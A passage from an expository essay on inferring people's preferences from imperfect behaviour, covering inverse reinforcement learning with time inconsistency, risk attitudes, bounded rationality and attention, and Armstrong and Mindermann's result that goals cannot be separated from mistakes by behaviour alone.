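Suppose donuts are worth 6 to Alice and the café 12, and k is 1 per step of delay. The nearer donut shop is 5 steps away. The second is 6 steps away, on the route to the café, which is 8 steps away. At the start, the café is worth 12/9, or 1.33, and the nearer donut shop is worth 6/6, or 1, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the door of the second shop, donuts are worth 6 because she can have them immediately, while the café, two steps further on, is worth only 12/3, or 4.

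Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She knows that Alice's route would end at a donut shop after 6 steps, which is worth only 0.86 to her at the start. A longer route avoids that shop and reaches the café in 10 steps, which is worth 12/11, or 1.09. This is more than the nearer donut shop is worth, so she takes the longer route.

An observer can learn a good deal from Alice's walk about how much she likes the café. If it were worth less than 9 to her, she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and if it were worth more than 18, she would have walked past the second one. These limits depend on her impatience. If k were 0.2, the café would have to be worth between 7.8 and 8.4. The observer therefore has to infer the bias and the preference together.

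Evans and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer an actor's preferences and biases from the path the actor takes. Their observer considers many possible actors, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise, and in whether they are naive, sophisticated or consistent over time. The observer then calculates how likely each of them would be to take the observed path. It concludes that Alice is either naive or very erratic. If Beth's detour passes a closed noodle shop, there is another explanation for it, which is that she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

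This approach can reverse the conclusion an observer would draw from counting choices. In one test, the same actor chose donuts twice and the café once, taking the long way to the café. An observer who allowed for inconsistency over time put the probability that the actor preferred the café at 59%. An observer who did not allow for it inferred a preference for donuts and treated the long walk as noise.

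Evans and colleagues then compared these inferences with people's judgements. They told 120 people that the actor knew the area and showed them earlier trips suggesting that the actor liked the café. These people rated four explanations for a walk like Alice's or Beth's, and gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people saw one of the walks without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned temptation less often than simpler possibilities, such as the actor not knowing that the nearer donut shop was open. The model also ranked temptation lower here, because temptation explains the walk only if the actor's tastes fall within a narrow range.

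In the last experiment, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% of them thought the actor preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It is still evidence against the idea that people simply assume others prefer whatever they choose most often, because nearly everyone would then have answered donuts.

Alice and Beth are invented, so no experiment could check whether these inferences about them were true. Evans and colleagues used human judgement as the standard on the grounds that people are good at reading preferences in simple, familiar situations. They acknowledge that the field needs other standards, especially for situations where people are less good at this.

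### Robots that expect caution

Other researchers have added attitudes to risk. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) starts from the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People prefer to draw from the first urn when red wins $10, and also when black does. No utility function can explain both choices, because together they would mean that fewer than half the balls in the second urn are red and fewer than half are black.

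Singh and colleagues assume that a driver considers several probability distributions possible and judges an uncertain cost by its average under the worst of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a collision that costs 100, and otherwise no cost. The average cost is 10. If a driver looks only at the worst 20% of outcomes, half of them are collisions, so he treats the cost as 50, as if a collision had a 50% chance. The observer has to infer from his driving which distributions he considers.

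They tested this by having ten people in a driving simulator follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. The method could imitate styles ranging from highly cautious to risk-neutral after about a minute of each person's driving. It predicted their driving better than a risk-neutral model, especially when a collision was possible. But a risk-neutral model is a weak baseline, since ordinary expected utility can also represent caution.

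*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) applies models of choice from behavioural economics to ride-sharing passengers deciding how to respond to price changes. Singh and colleagues object that this method requires the observer to know in advance the form of the person's attitude to risk.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, gave robots a model of people that combines cumulative prospect theory with the usual random noise. In an online study, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would cost them a $500 ticket, but stopping would make them late and also cost a fine. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating was the better choice on average, but most people still stopped. The noisily rational model could not account for most people choosing the worse option.

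In another experiment, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. A robot that assumed noisy rationality predicted that people would build the unstable tower. In a laboratory study, ten people built the stable one in 75% of trials, so this robot often reached for the cup they wanted. When the robot instead used prospect theory to predict their choices, people finished faster, the arm travelled a shorter distance, and people rated the work as more efficient.

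The practical benefit is clear, but the experiment is weak evidence for prospect theory. Anyone who values 105 points less than five times as much as 20 would maximise expected utility by building the stable tower. Kwon and colleagues' noisily rational robot did not allow for this because it valued every point equally. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates from 1992, prospect theory also predicts the wrong tower, valuing the unstable one at 15.7 and the stable one at 14.0. Kwon and colleagues fitted the theory's parameters to the choices they wanted to explain. They warn that the extra parameters could lead a robot to overfit when it has little data.

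Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a 2024 method for training language models, also borrows from prospect theory. It scores answers as gains or losses relative to a reference point, using a value function modelled on Kahneman and Tversky's.

### Mistakes as the result of limited thought

Prospect theory describes people's errors but doesn't explain why they make them. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon developed a general explanation in the 1950s, called bounded rationality. People who can't work everything out often settle for an option that is good enough.

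Researchers in artificial intelligence later turned the idea into a question about algorithms. Ho and Griffiths (2021) explain in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that someone who tried to calculate the consequences of every possible action might never act. A better standard is the way of deciding that gives the best results once the time and effort spent thinking are counted against it. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed a version of this standard for psychology, called resource-rational analysis.

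Suppose one of two trucks has a lunch worth 10 points to the student and the other has one worth 8, and he doesn't know which is which. Choosing at random gets him 9 on average. If the effort of reading the menus takes away half a point, he should read them, because he ends up with 9.5. If it takes away 1.5 points, he should choose at random, even though he will get the worse lunch half the time. An observer who ignored that effort would think he liked both lunches equally.

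The same reasoning can explain some known biases. Someone who judges a gamble by imagining a few of its outcomes gets steadier estimates by focusing on the extreme ones, although this makes the estimates systematically wrong. The reasoning also leads to new predictions. Ho and Griffiths describe a study that tracked people's eyes as they chose among three snacks. People looked longer at the snacks they valued more. This makes sense if each glance gives only a rough impression of a snack's value, since accuracy matters most for the snacks people are most likely to choose.

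Noisy rationality is a poor model of limited thought, even with a low β, because its formula uses the exact value of every action, including all its later consequences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person would have to estimate every value perfectly to follow the formula perfectly. A noisily rational chess player, for example, would work out every move's consequences to the end of the game and still sometimes choose a worse move.

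The two accounts also predict different mistakes. At β = 1, a noisily rational person choosing between two actions whose values differ by 10 points picks the worse one about once in 22,000 tries. Someone who doesn't look far enough ahead may pick it every time, because he never notices that it is worse. How often he goes wrong depends on how hard the consequences are to foresee, and disastrous ones can be as hard to foresee as trivial ones.

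Many researchers keep the formula anyway. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses it as a common choice that can handle unsystematic errors, but acknowledges that it leaves out other kinds. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) combines it with a limited search for plans, so the actor's values are only estimates.

### Goals behind plans that fail

People can often tell what someone was trying to do even when the attempt fails. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, note that even 18-month-old infants offer help to adults whose plans have gone wrong. Such inferences are difficult for an observer who assumes that people are noisily rational. Suppose someone uses his only key on a door, and a second locked door still stands between him and a red gem. If he knew the value of every action, as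 the observer assumes, he would almost never waste the key this way while trying to get the gem. The observer therefore concludes that he probably wants something else.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that the actor plans a few steps, carries them out and then plans again. He considers possible states one at a time and tends to pick those that seem close to the goal, using a rough guess at the remaining distance that ignores locked doors. After a limited number of states, he stops and heads for the last one he considered. The limit varies at random and averages 38 states with the settings they used to generate much of their data, in puzzles with about 100,000 states. The actor can easily use up his key because he hasn't yet thought about the second door.

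The observer keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. The observer drops guesses that don't match the actor's next move, and extends the remaining plans only when the actor reaches the end of them. This takes much less computation than ordinary Bayesian IRL, which has to work out a complete policy for every possible goal before the actor moves.

The table shows how often each method's top guess was correct three quarters of the way through an actor's path. In the last column, Bayesian IRL received the actors' complete paths in advance to guide its calculations, an advantage it could not have in practice.

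| Puzzle | Limited planner | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL given the paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems (3 goals) | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks (5 goals) | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers (20 goals) | 87% | 5% | 100% |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did badly in the larger puzzles mainly because its calculations did not finish. When it was given the paths in advance, it did slightly better than the limited planner by this measure, so these figures are evidence for faster computation more than for a better account of mistakes. With the doors and keys, the limited planner took about 3 seconds to start, while ordinary Bayesian IRL took 55 minutes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their method on the paths of five people, and it identified the right goal 79% of the time for the gems and 73% for the words.

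The evidence about mistakes comes from comparing the models' inferences with people's. Eight people watched ten paths through the gem puzzle, six of which were inefficient or failed, and judged the actor's goal as they watched. The limited planner's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. In one path, the actor turned back to fetch a second key, which he needed only for the blue gem. People changed their guess to the blue gem, but Bayesian IRL still rated the yellow one as more likely because it treated turning back as a random error.

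*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two more kinds of mistake to the limited planner. An actor may briefly confuse his goal with a similar one, for example by spelling "paer" when he means "pear", or he may do something he didn't intend, such as dropping a block. In the gem puzzle, the full model's correlation with the judgements of 18 people was 0.87.

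On one path, the actor opened the first door to the red gem and locked himself out of ever reaching it. People immediately became confident that he wanted the red gem. The noisily rational model gave less weight to the red gem and more to the yellow one, the only gem he could still reach. But when the only mistakes were a few false steps, the noisily rational model matched people slightly better than the full model did. Alanqary and colleagues designed the paths to contain particular mistakes, so the study does not show how common each kind is in everyday life.

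### Overlooking things

A person may also plan well but leave something out of the plan. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who first decides which objects to pay attention to, then plans as if the others did not exist. Considering each object takes one point of effort. A car in the passing lane is worth that effort because ignoring it could cause a crash, but a parked car well out of the way is not. Habit also affects what the driver notices. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look for ice, while someone from southern California may ignore it.

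The observer must infer these habits from the driving. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers on a simple grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. They could infer a driver's tendency to notice or ignore ice and cones quite accurately, but had more trouble with parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that even drivers inclined to ignore parked cars usually paid attention to them, so the habit rarely affected their driving.

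Banerjee and colleagues then tested whether ordinary IRL could describe an inattentive driver by giving him unusual desires. The simulated driver tended to overlook ice, so he drove over two icy patches about equally often. The IRL observer could add a reward for driving on ice and adjust both the discounting and the noise. The best explanation it found was that the driver liked ice and was rather erratic. When they simulated a driver like that, he sometimes failed to reach his destination, and he mostly drove over the first patch and avoided the second.

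This example shows that a false reward function cannot always reproduce the effects of a bias, even in the situation where the observer learned that function. It doesn't show how often such failures occur, because Banerjee and colleagues chose the situation to make the point. They also generated the behaviour with their own attention model, so that model was bound to fit it.

In a more realistic simulator based on recorded traffic, they recovered the attention habits of 215 simulated drivers from 12 minutes of driving each. The observer already knew what these drivers wanted. With a real driver, the observer would have to infer both desires and attention habits, and the driver might notice new things along the way, which the model does not allow.

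### People who are still learning what they like

Most of these methods assume that the actor has settled tastes and knows what they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider someone who is still learning what he likes, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before discovering that he likes thrillers best. If an observer treats his early choices as evidence of settled tastes, it will underestimate how much he likes thrillers.

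They prove that what an observer can learn depends on how the person learns. Suppose we know only that the person's average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. By recommending whatever the person chose last time, the observer can then do nearly as well as the person does. But no method is guaranteed to find out how much the person likes the other options. For example, someone who watches only thrillers may dislike every other genre or like all genres equally, and the observer can't tell which from those choices alone.

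The observer can learn more if the person chooses with noisy rationality based on his current estimates, and those estimates approach the truth quickly enough. It can count how often he chooses each option and use the exponential formula to turn the frequencies into rewards. Suppose thrillers are worth 1 point more to him than comedies and β is 1. He doesn't know which he prefers for his first 100 films, so he chooses evenly, but after that he knows his taste and picks thrillers 73% of the time. The observer's estimate of the difference rises from 0.89 after 1,000 films to 0.99 after 10,000, because the early choices make up a smaller share of the total.

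These guarantees cover only people who eventually get things right, not someone whose false belief lasts or who gives up on a genre after one bad film. The second result also relies on noisy rationality, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues themselves say is not a model of bounded rationality. They leave more realistic learners to future work.

### A long list of biases

An engineer who wants to include human biases has to decide which ones. Ho and Griffiths say that decades of research have produced a long list of mistakes people make in specific situations. Adding some of these to a model may make it more accurate in those situations, but it is hard to know which ones will matter in a new one. In the cup-stacking study, for example, prospect theory with its usual parameter values gives so much weight to a 20% chance of winning that it predicts people will choose the unstable tower, but most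 people chose the stable one.

Ho and Griffiths reply that resource-rational analysis could replace much of the list with a single principle. If biases come from using limited mental resources well, an observer can work out which biases to expect in an unfamiliar situation. But the observer then has to know what the resources are and how much effort each kind of thinking takes. A student who doesn't read the menus, for example, may find reading tiring, or he may not care what he eats. The principle may also need supplementing. Banerjee and colleagues had to add habits of attention to their model of a driver by hand because efficient use of attention did not account for them.

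Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend their planner more modestly. It cannot capture every aspect of human planning, but it worked reasonably well on paths made by real people and by several other kinds of simulated planner. On this view, a rough model of limited thought is useful even if incomplete, just as people's own rough ideas about each other are. Another option is to learn the planner from data instead of listing biases.

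Evans and colleagues propose including many possible biases in the model and treating which ones apply as uncertain. They write each actor as a short computer program, so adding a bias means changing a few lines. The disadvantage is that every added bias gives the observer another way to explain the same behaviour. Alice, for example, may have been tempted, misinformed or careless.

Even knowing the bias exactly may not be enough. Skalse and Abate prove this for hyperbolic discounting, and we can see why by changing the rewards in their gym example.

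| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 19 |
| Exercising | −16 | −56 |
| Going home after buying | 0 | −40 |
| Benefit of exercise | 30 | 30 |
| Total for buying and exercising, without discounting | 13 | −7 |

With k at 1, the second plan has the same value in advance as the first, since 19 − 56/2 + 30/3 is also 1. After buying, exercising is again worse than going home by 1 point. The two reward functions therefore produce the same behaviour in naive, sophisticated and resolute actors, including the same frequency of random mistakes. Going home without buying is worth 0 under both, so a machine designed to correct the person's impatience would send him to the gym under the first and keep him at home under the second.

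Skalse and Abate show that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment where the task ends after a limited number of steps, whenever the machine weighs the next step differently from the person it observed. More observations of the same kind would not remove it. To rule out the second reward function, the observer needs an assumption it did not learn from watching, such as that nobody minds going home that much.

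## Can a person's goals be separated from their mistakes?

In Skalse and Abate's gym example, the observer knew exactly how impatient the person was but still could not tell which of two reward functions he had. Observers usually know less than that, so they have to infer the planner and the reward function together from the same behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, imagines that we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what someone would do after any sequence of experiences. He asks how we could use these to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes the practical limits on data and computing, but he considers it wide open even for simple decisions in a toy world.

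A machine that relies on a table of what a person would do can only do the same. To do better, it has to know which of the person's actions were mistakes, so that it can change those and keep the rest. Engineers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but Christiano points out that this doesn't show which parts of someone's behaviour are good.

### Any goal can fit any behaviour

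Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is not enough to separate a person's goals from their mistakes. Suppose Nora eats a slice of cake every evening, and when a friend asks about it the next morning, she says she wishes she hadn't. An observer knows her whole policy π, which covers what she would do in every possible situation. The observer wants to split π into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π.

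The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p that produces π when given R. To prove it, let p be a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. With this planner, Nora would eat the cake and regret it in the morning whether she loved cake, hated it or cared only about collecting stamps, so her behaviour rules out none of these.

| How Nora turns wants into actions | What she wants | What a machine would do for her |
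|---|---|---|
| She does what is best for her goals | Cake, and to sound sorry about it | Buy more cake |
| She gives in to temptation | Good health more than cake | Keep cake out of the house |
| She acts the same way whatever she wants | Nothing | Anything at all |
| She takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what she does | Keep her life as it is |
| She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid everything she does | Stop her from doing any of it |

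Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs in the last three rows degenerate. The indifferent planner, in the third row, produces π from any reward function, including one that is zero everywhere. The greedy planner maximizes only the immediate reward. It produces π if the reward function gives 1 point for whatever Nora does in each situation and nothing for any other action. On this reading, she enjoys both eating the cake and saying that she regrets it, so her regret is not evidence of a mistake. The last row puts a minus sign in front of both the greedy planner and its reward function, and the two signs cancel out.

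The same method works on sensible pairs of goals and planners. If Nora's behaviour fits a pair in which she wants to be healthy but gives in to temptation, it also fits a pair in which she wants to be unhealthy and her planner reverses every goal before acting on it.

The ambiguities that remain when people behave optimally are less serious, because an observer can reduce them by watching people in more environments. Watching Nora in more environments would not help, because the observer already knows what she would do in every one. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

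### How much a machine could lose by guessing

A machine that cannot identify Nora's reward function might still look for a cautious policy that does fairly well whatever she wants. A result by Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply here, limits how well this can work. Let m be the machine's policy. Its regret, in the technical sense, is the gap between the best total reward that any policy could earn and the total that m earns:

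Reg(m, R) = V*(R) − V(m, R)

For every policy m, there is some reward function under which m's regret is at least half the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

We can see why by comparing R with −R. Under R, the machine's regret is the best possible total minus the machine's total. Under −R, every total changes sign, so the regret is the machine's total under R minus the worst possible total under R. The two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst totals, which is the largest possible regret under R, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. Choosing the R with the largest gap gives the result.

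Suppose a machine decides each day whether to put cake in Nora's fridge. Either cake is worth 1 point to her and an empty fridge −1, or the reverse, and the machine doesn't know which. If it always buys cake and she doesn't want it, she gets −1 a day instead of 1, a loss of 2 points. If it tosses a coin each day, she averages 0 whatever she wants. That is a loss of 1 point a day, and no policy can guarantee a smaller one.

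This is a worst case. A machine could expect to do far better if it had good reason to treat one reward function as much more probable, but Nora's behaviour alone could not provide that reason.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

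If a pair fits, applying its planner to its reward function generates Nora's behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit, because they need only that shortest program and a few extra instructions, such as "give 1 point for whatever this program does". Suppose the shortest program is a million bits long, and the instructions for applying a planner and for building a degenerate pair take 200 bits each. Then no pair that fits can be shorter than about 999,800 bits, and the degenerate pairs need about 1,000,200.

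Simplicity also does little to distinguish a sensible pair from its reverse, since they differ only by two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that count a program's running time as well as its length, and found that the degenerate pairs still did well. Limiting the complexity of only one half of the pair fails too, because the indifferent planner comes with the simplest possible reward function and the greedy planner is very simple.

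They also conjecture that any pair people would find sensible is much more complex than the behaviour, because it has to contain a great deal of information about mistakes. In one experiment on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible pair would have to specify how large this error is for each person and each product, including why it seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need none of this information, because Nora never makes a mistake in the first two and makes only mistakes in the third.

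This half is weaker because a sensible pair could be very long and still be the shortest description of the behaviour. If Nora's brain contains something like wants and something like a planner, describing them might be the most compact way to reproduce what she does. Under the usual rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so ten extra bits would make a degenerate pair about 1,000 times less probable than the sensible one. The same penalty would apply to the two minus signs, although their length depends on the programming language. If a language's basic search looked for the lowest number instead of the highest, the reversed planner could be the shorter one.

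Physics has a similar ambiguity. Physicists explain the history of the universe by its starting conditions and its laws, but they could instead propose an empty start and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. But two theories that make the same predictions are equally good for most of a physicist's purposes, while a machine built to help Nora will pursue her reward function and try to correct her planner, so it matters a great deal how the machine separates the two.

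### What the theorem leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows how Nora would behave in every situation. This makes their result stronger, because watching her for longer would not help. Asking her what she wants wouldn't help either, since the observer already knows every answer she would give. Her answers become evidence about what she wants only if the observer assumes that she understands herself and tells the truth.

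The theorem also allows the planner to be any function from reward functions to policies, and the result depends mostly on this assumption. An observer who assumes that Nora is noisily rational rules out the indifferent planner from the start. The theorem therefore shows only that a successful method of inferring goals needs some restriction on planners or reward functions that does not come from behaviour.

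Evidence about how people reach their decisions might help to separate their goals from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a full house, who can lose only if her opponent, Bob, holds two particular cards. Bob has been playing very confidently, and she decides to stay in. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob is unlikely to have those cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. Both calculations lead to the same action. Someone who could read her thoughts as a computer program might see which one she used, if they knew what each part of the program stood for.

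Knowing an agent's complete program may not be enough to determine its goals. Armstrong describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a second button. The outsider may have forced the agent to abandon its goal, freed it from a constraint that kept it from its goal, or changed which button it enjoys pressing. The program is equally consistent with all three descriptions.

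In the discussion below Armstrong's essay, several readers argue that a few obvious restrictions would be enough. One proposes assuming that people are much better than random at getting what they want and that their planners are quick to compute. Another says he picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which counts against any reward function that favours stabbing. Armstrong replies that each restriction removes some bad pairs of planner and reward function but leaves many others, and that adding enough restrictions amounts to writing out the sensible pair by hand. Neither side has shown how many it would take. The restrictions could also be false. People may, for reasons they do not understand, be making the distant future worse than random actions would, and a machine that assumed they were better than random would infer that they wanted that future.

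How much the problem matters also depends on the task. Christiano accepts that a simple model of mistakes is good enough for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally. He doubts it would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

### Assuming what counts as a mistake

People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from watching behaviour. These include assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. One response to the theorem is to accept that machines need such assumptions too, and to write them down.

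One possible assumption is that people's regrets are accurate. If so, Nora's remark to her friend is evidence that eating the cake was a mistake. But people also lie, or say what others want to hear. The essay *Normative assumptions* points out that a machine can't avoid this problem by learning from statements that people have labelled honest or dishonest, because the labels are also human statements.

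The essay suggests that much of our idea of rationality is a theory of what should not matter to a decision. If a buyer offers less for something after hearing a low random number, most people would call that a bias. If he offers less because the seller insulted him, that seems more reasonable, and it seems more reasonable still if the seller insulted him on a live broadcast. He lowers his offer in all three cases, but people judge them differently because they think that insults and reputations matter and that random numbers don't. An observer who did not share this view could not learn it from a record of the buyer's offers.

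In the 1970s, the philosopher Donald Davidson worked on a similar problem, asking how someone could interpret a speaker of a completely unknown language. What a speaker says depends on what the words mean and on what she believes, so the interpreter has to work out both at once. *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) compares this with decision theory, where choices depend on beliefs and desires together. Davidson's solution relies on the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right. In his words, she should come out as "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards.

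Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, applies charity to the wider problem of working out what a man called Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean, given every physical fact about him. Under Lewis's version of charity, we attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, which in our opinion are roughly those we would have had in his place. We allow for the differences his life has made, since he may have seen misleading evidence, for example, or learned to like raw eel. Lewis adds a rationalization principle, under which Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, his actions would maximize expected utility given those beliefs and desires.

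These principles exclude all three degenerate pairs. If Nora wanted nothing, she would have no reason to eat cake, so the rationalization principle rules out the indifferent planner. The greedy pair makes her perfectly rational, but charity counts against it, because hardly anyone's only wish is to do exactly what they already do. The reversed pair conflicts with both principles.

Lewis also holds that principles like these implicitly define what "belief" and "desire" mean. If he is right, the numbers in the degenerate pairs would not count as desires, so the pairs are not rival theories of what Nora desires. This is a good answer to someone who doubts that Nora wants anything, but it is less useful to an engineer who has to choose between the first two rows of the table, where she either likes cake or gives in to temptation. Both readings give her ordinary desires, and Lewis asks people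 to fit his principles only "for the most part, more or less".

A charitable interpretation also depends on the interpreter. Someone who never eats sugar may see mostly mistakes in Nora's evenings, where someone who eats cake every day may see none. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which answers to the Allais problem were rational.

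Another assumption is that a person's wants fit together. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a cousin of the French president would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, although he has never met this person or seen anyone in the family near a scorpion. He infers this from a concern for health that nearly everyone shares. If an observer knew from the rest of Nora's life how much she valued her health, they could ask whether the cake fits with that. But some wants depend on false beliefs. If someone smokes only because he thinks it is harmless, the observer may understand him perfectly, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help him smoke.

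### Learning how people plan

Another response is to assume less about people's mistakes and learn the planner from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this approach. It gives the example of a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline and still misses the deadline. He probably underestimated the work. But an observer who attributed all his mistakes to impatience might conclude that he enjoys writing late at night, and a machine acting on that conclusion might delete his draft so that he could write it again.

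Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This does not rule out the reversed pair, because the person's wants could be reversed in every task. They therefore also assume either that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person plans close to optimally.

They tested both versions on simulated actors moving around 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties and a move sometimes slipped sideways. One actor planned optimally. Two were impatient, one in the naive way and one in the sophisticated way. Another looked only a few steps ahead, one was too confident that its moves would succeed, and one was not confident enough. Each of the six also had a version that chose noisily, making 12 actors in all.

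The observer saw 8,000 policies from an actor. Its model of the planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. When the rewards behind 7,000 of the policies were known, the observer trained the network on those policies and then searched for the rewards that best explained the other 1,000. When no rewards were known, it first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal actor, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the observed policies. Shah and colleagues then calculated what percentage of the maximum true reward a machine would earn by planning optimally for the inferred rewards. The last two columns average their results for the actors without and with noise.

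| How the observer models the planner | All 12 actors | 6 without noise | 6 with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes that it is optimal | 67% | 87% | 47% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 92% |
| Learns it from a near-optimal start | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Learns it without that start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Uses an exact planning algorithm | 72% | 96% | 48% |

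Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming either optimality or noisy rationality. When the observer adjusted the planner and the rewards in turn instead of together, it earned 85% with the near-optimal start. Without that start, it earned −4%, meaning it ran into more penalties than rewards.

Shah and colleagues are more pessimistic in the paper's abstract, where they write that the loss from replacing exact planning with a neural network "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the planner. They base this on the optimal actor, for whom the exact algorithm earned 98% and the learned planners about 87%. The exact algorithm also did better with most of the biased actors when they chose without noise. But it did badly with noisy actors, and over all 12 actors it earned 13 to 18 points less than the learned planners. The full results therefore favour learning more than the abstract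 suggests. However, the paper didn't test an exact algorithm that allowed for noise, which might have beaten all the others.

The experiment is also an easy test of whether an observer can separate goals from mistakes. An observer who wrongly assumed that the biased actors were optimal still earned 83% to 88% when the actors' behavior had no noise, about the same as with the optimal actor. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because most of the reward comes from finding the best square and staying there, and a biased actor who eventually gets there has shown where it is. Noise caused most of the loss in reward. The best evidence for learning how an actor plans comes from the two impatient actors with noise. For them, the planner learned from known rewards earned about 99%, compared with about 76% under the assumption of noisy rationality.

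The results without a near-optimal start illustrate the theorem. Shah and colleagues changed the walls of the grid and tested how well each method predicted the actors' moves. For the optimal actor, the planner learned without that start predicted 72% of moves correctly, more than any other method, yet the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. The exact algorithm predicted only 26% of moves but earned 98%. Several moves are often equally good, so a model can predict poorly without being wrong. Even so, the method with the best predictions was one of the two worst for helping.

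Shah and colleagues did not test real people, who may plan differently in different kinds of task. Their additional assumptions are also normative, since we cannot tell by observation whether someone plans almost optimally or what he wanted in the training tasks. But these assumptions are weaker than assuming a particular bias, and researchers can check them in some settings.

### Later attempts

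Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, narrow down people's goals without modelling the planner. Their observer watches several people who share goals but pursue them imperfectly, and knows an upper limit on the reward each person loses through mistakes. The observer keeps every reward function under which nobody loses more than their limit. Observing another person either shrinks this set or leaves it unchanged.

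Suppose two people share a reward function that divides 1 point among cake, fruit and nuts. One eats cake half the time and fruit the other half. The other eats cake half the time and nuts the other half. An observer knows that each loses at most half a point by not always choosing the best food. The observer can rule out a reward function that values only fruit, because the second person would lose the whole point, and one that values only nuts, because the first person would. A function that values only cake remains possible, even though both people eat something else half the time. So does one that divides the point equally between fruit and nuts.

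Kim and colleagues prove that the observer can recover suitable reward functions even if everyone makes substantial mistakes, as long as their mistakes differ enough and the limits are tight. They also construct cases in which standard methods based on noisy rationality or on ranking people by skill always leave a sizeable error, while their own method can make the error as small as one likes. Their experiments in a grid world and in training a language model agreed with the theory.

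The limits rule out the reversed pair, because under its reward function a fairly competent person would be losing nearly everything. They do not rule out a constant reward function, so Kim and colleagues need extra steps to avoid it. The limits are also normative assumptions. An employer might measure how often robot operators fail at tasks with known goals, but it is much less clear how anyone could know how far Nora's evenings fall short of what she wants without first knowing what that is.

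Other recent work also restricts the planner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that people eventually learn what is good for them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains under each of the standard models of behaviour. Neither contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because they allowed any planner.

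### Preferences that people construct as they choose

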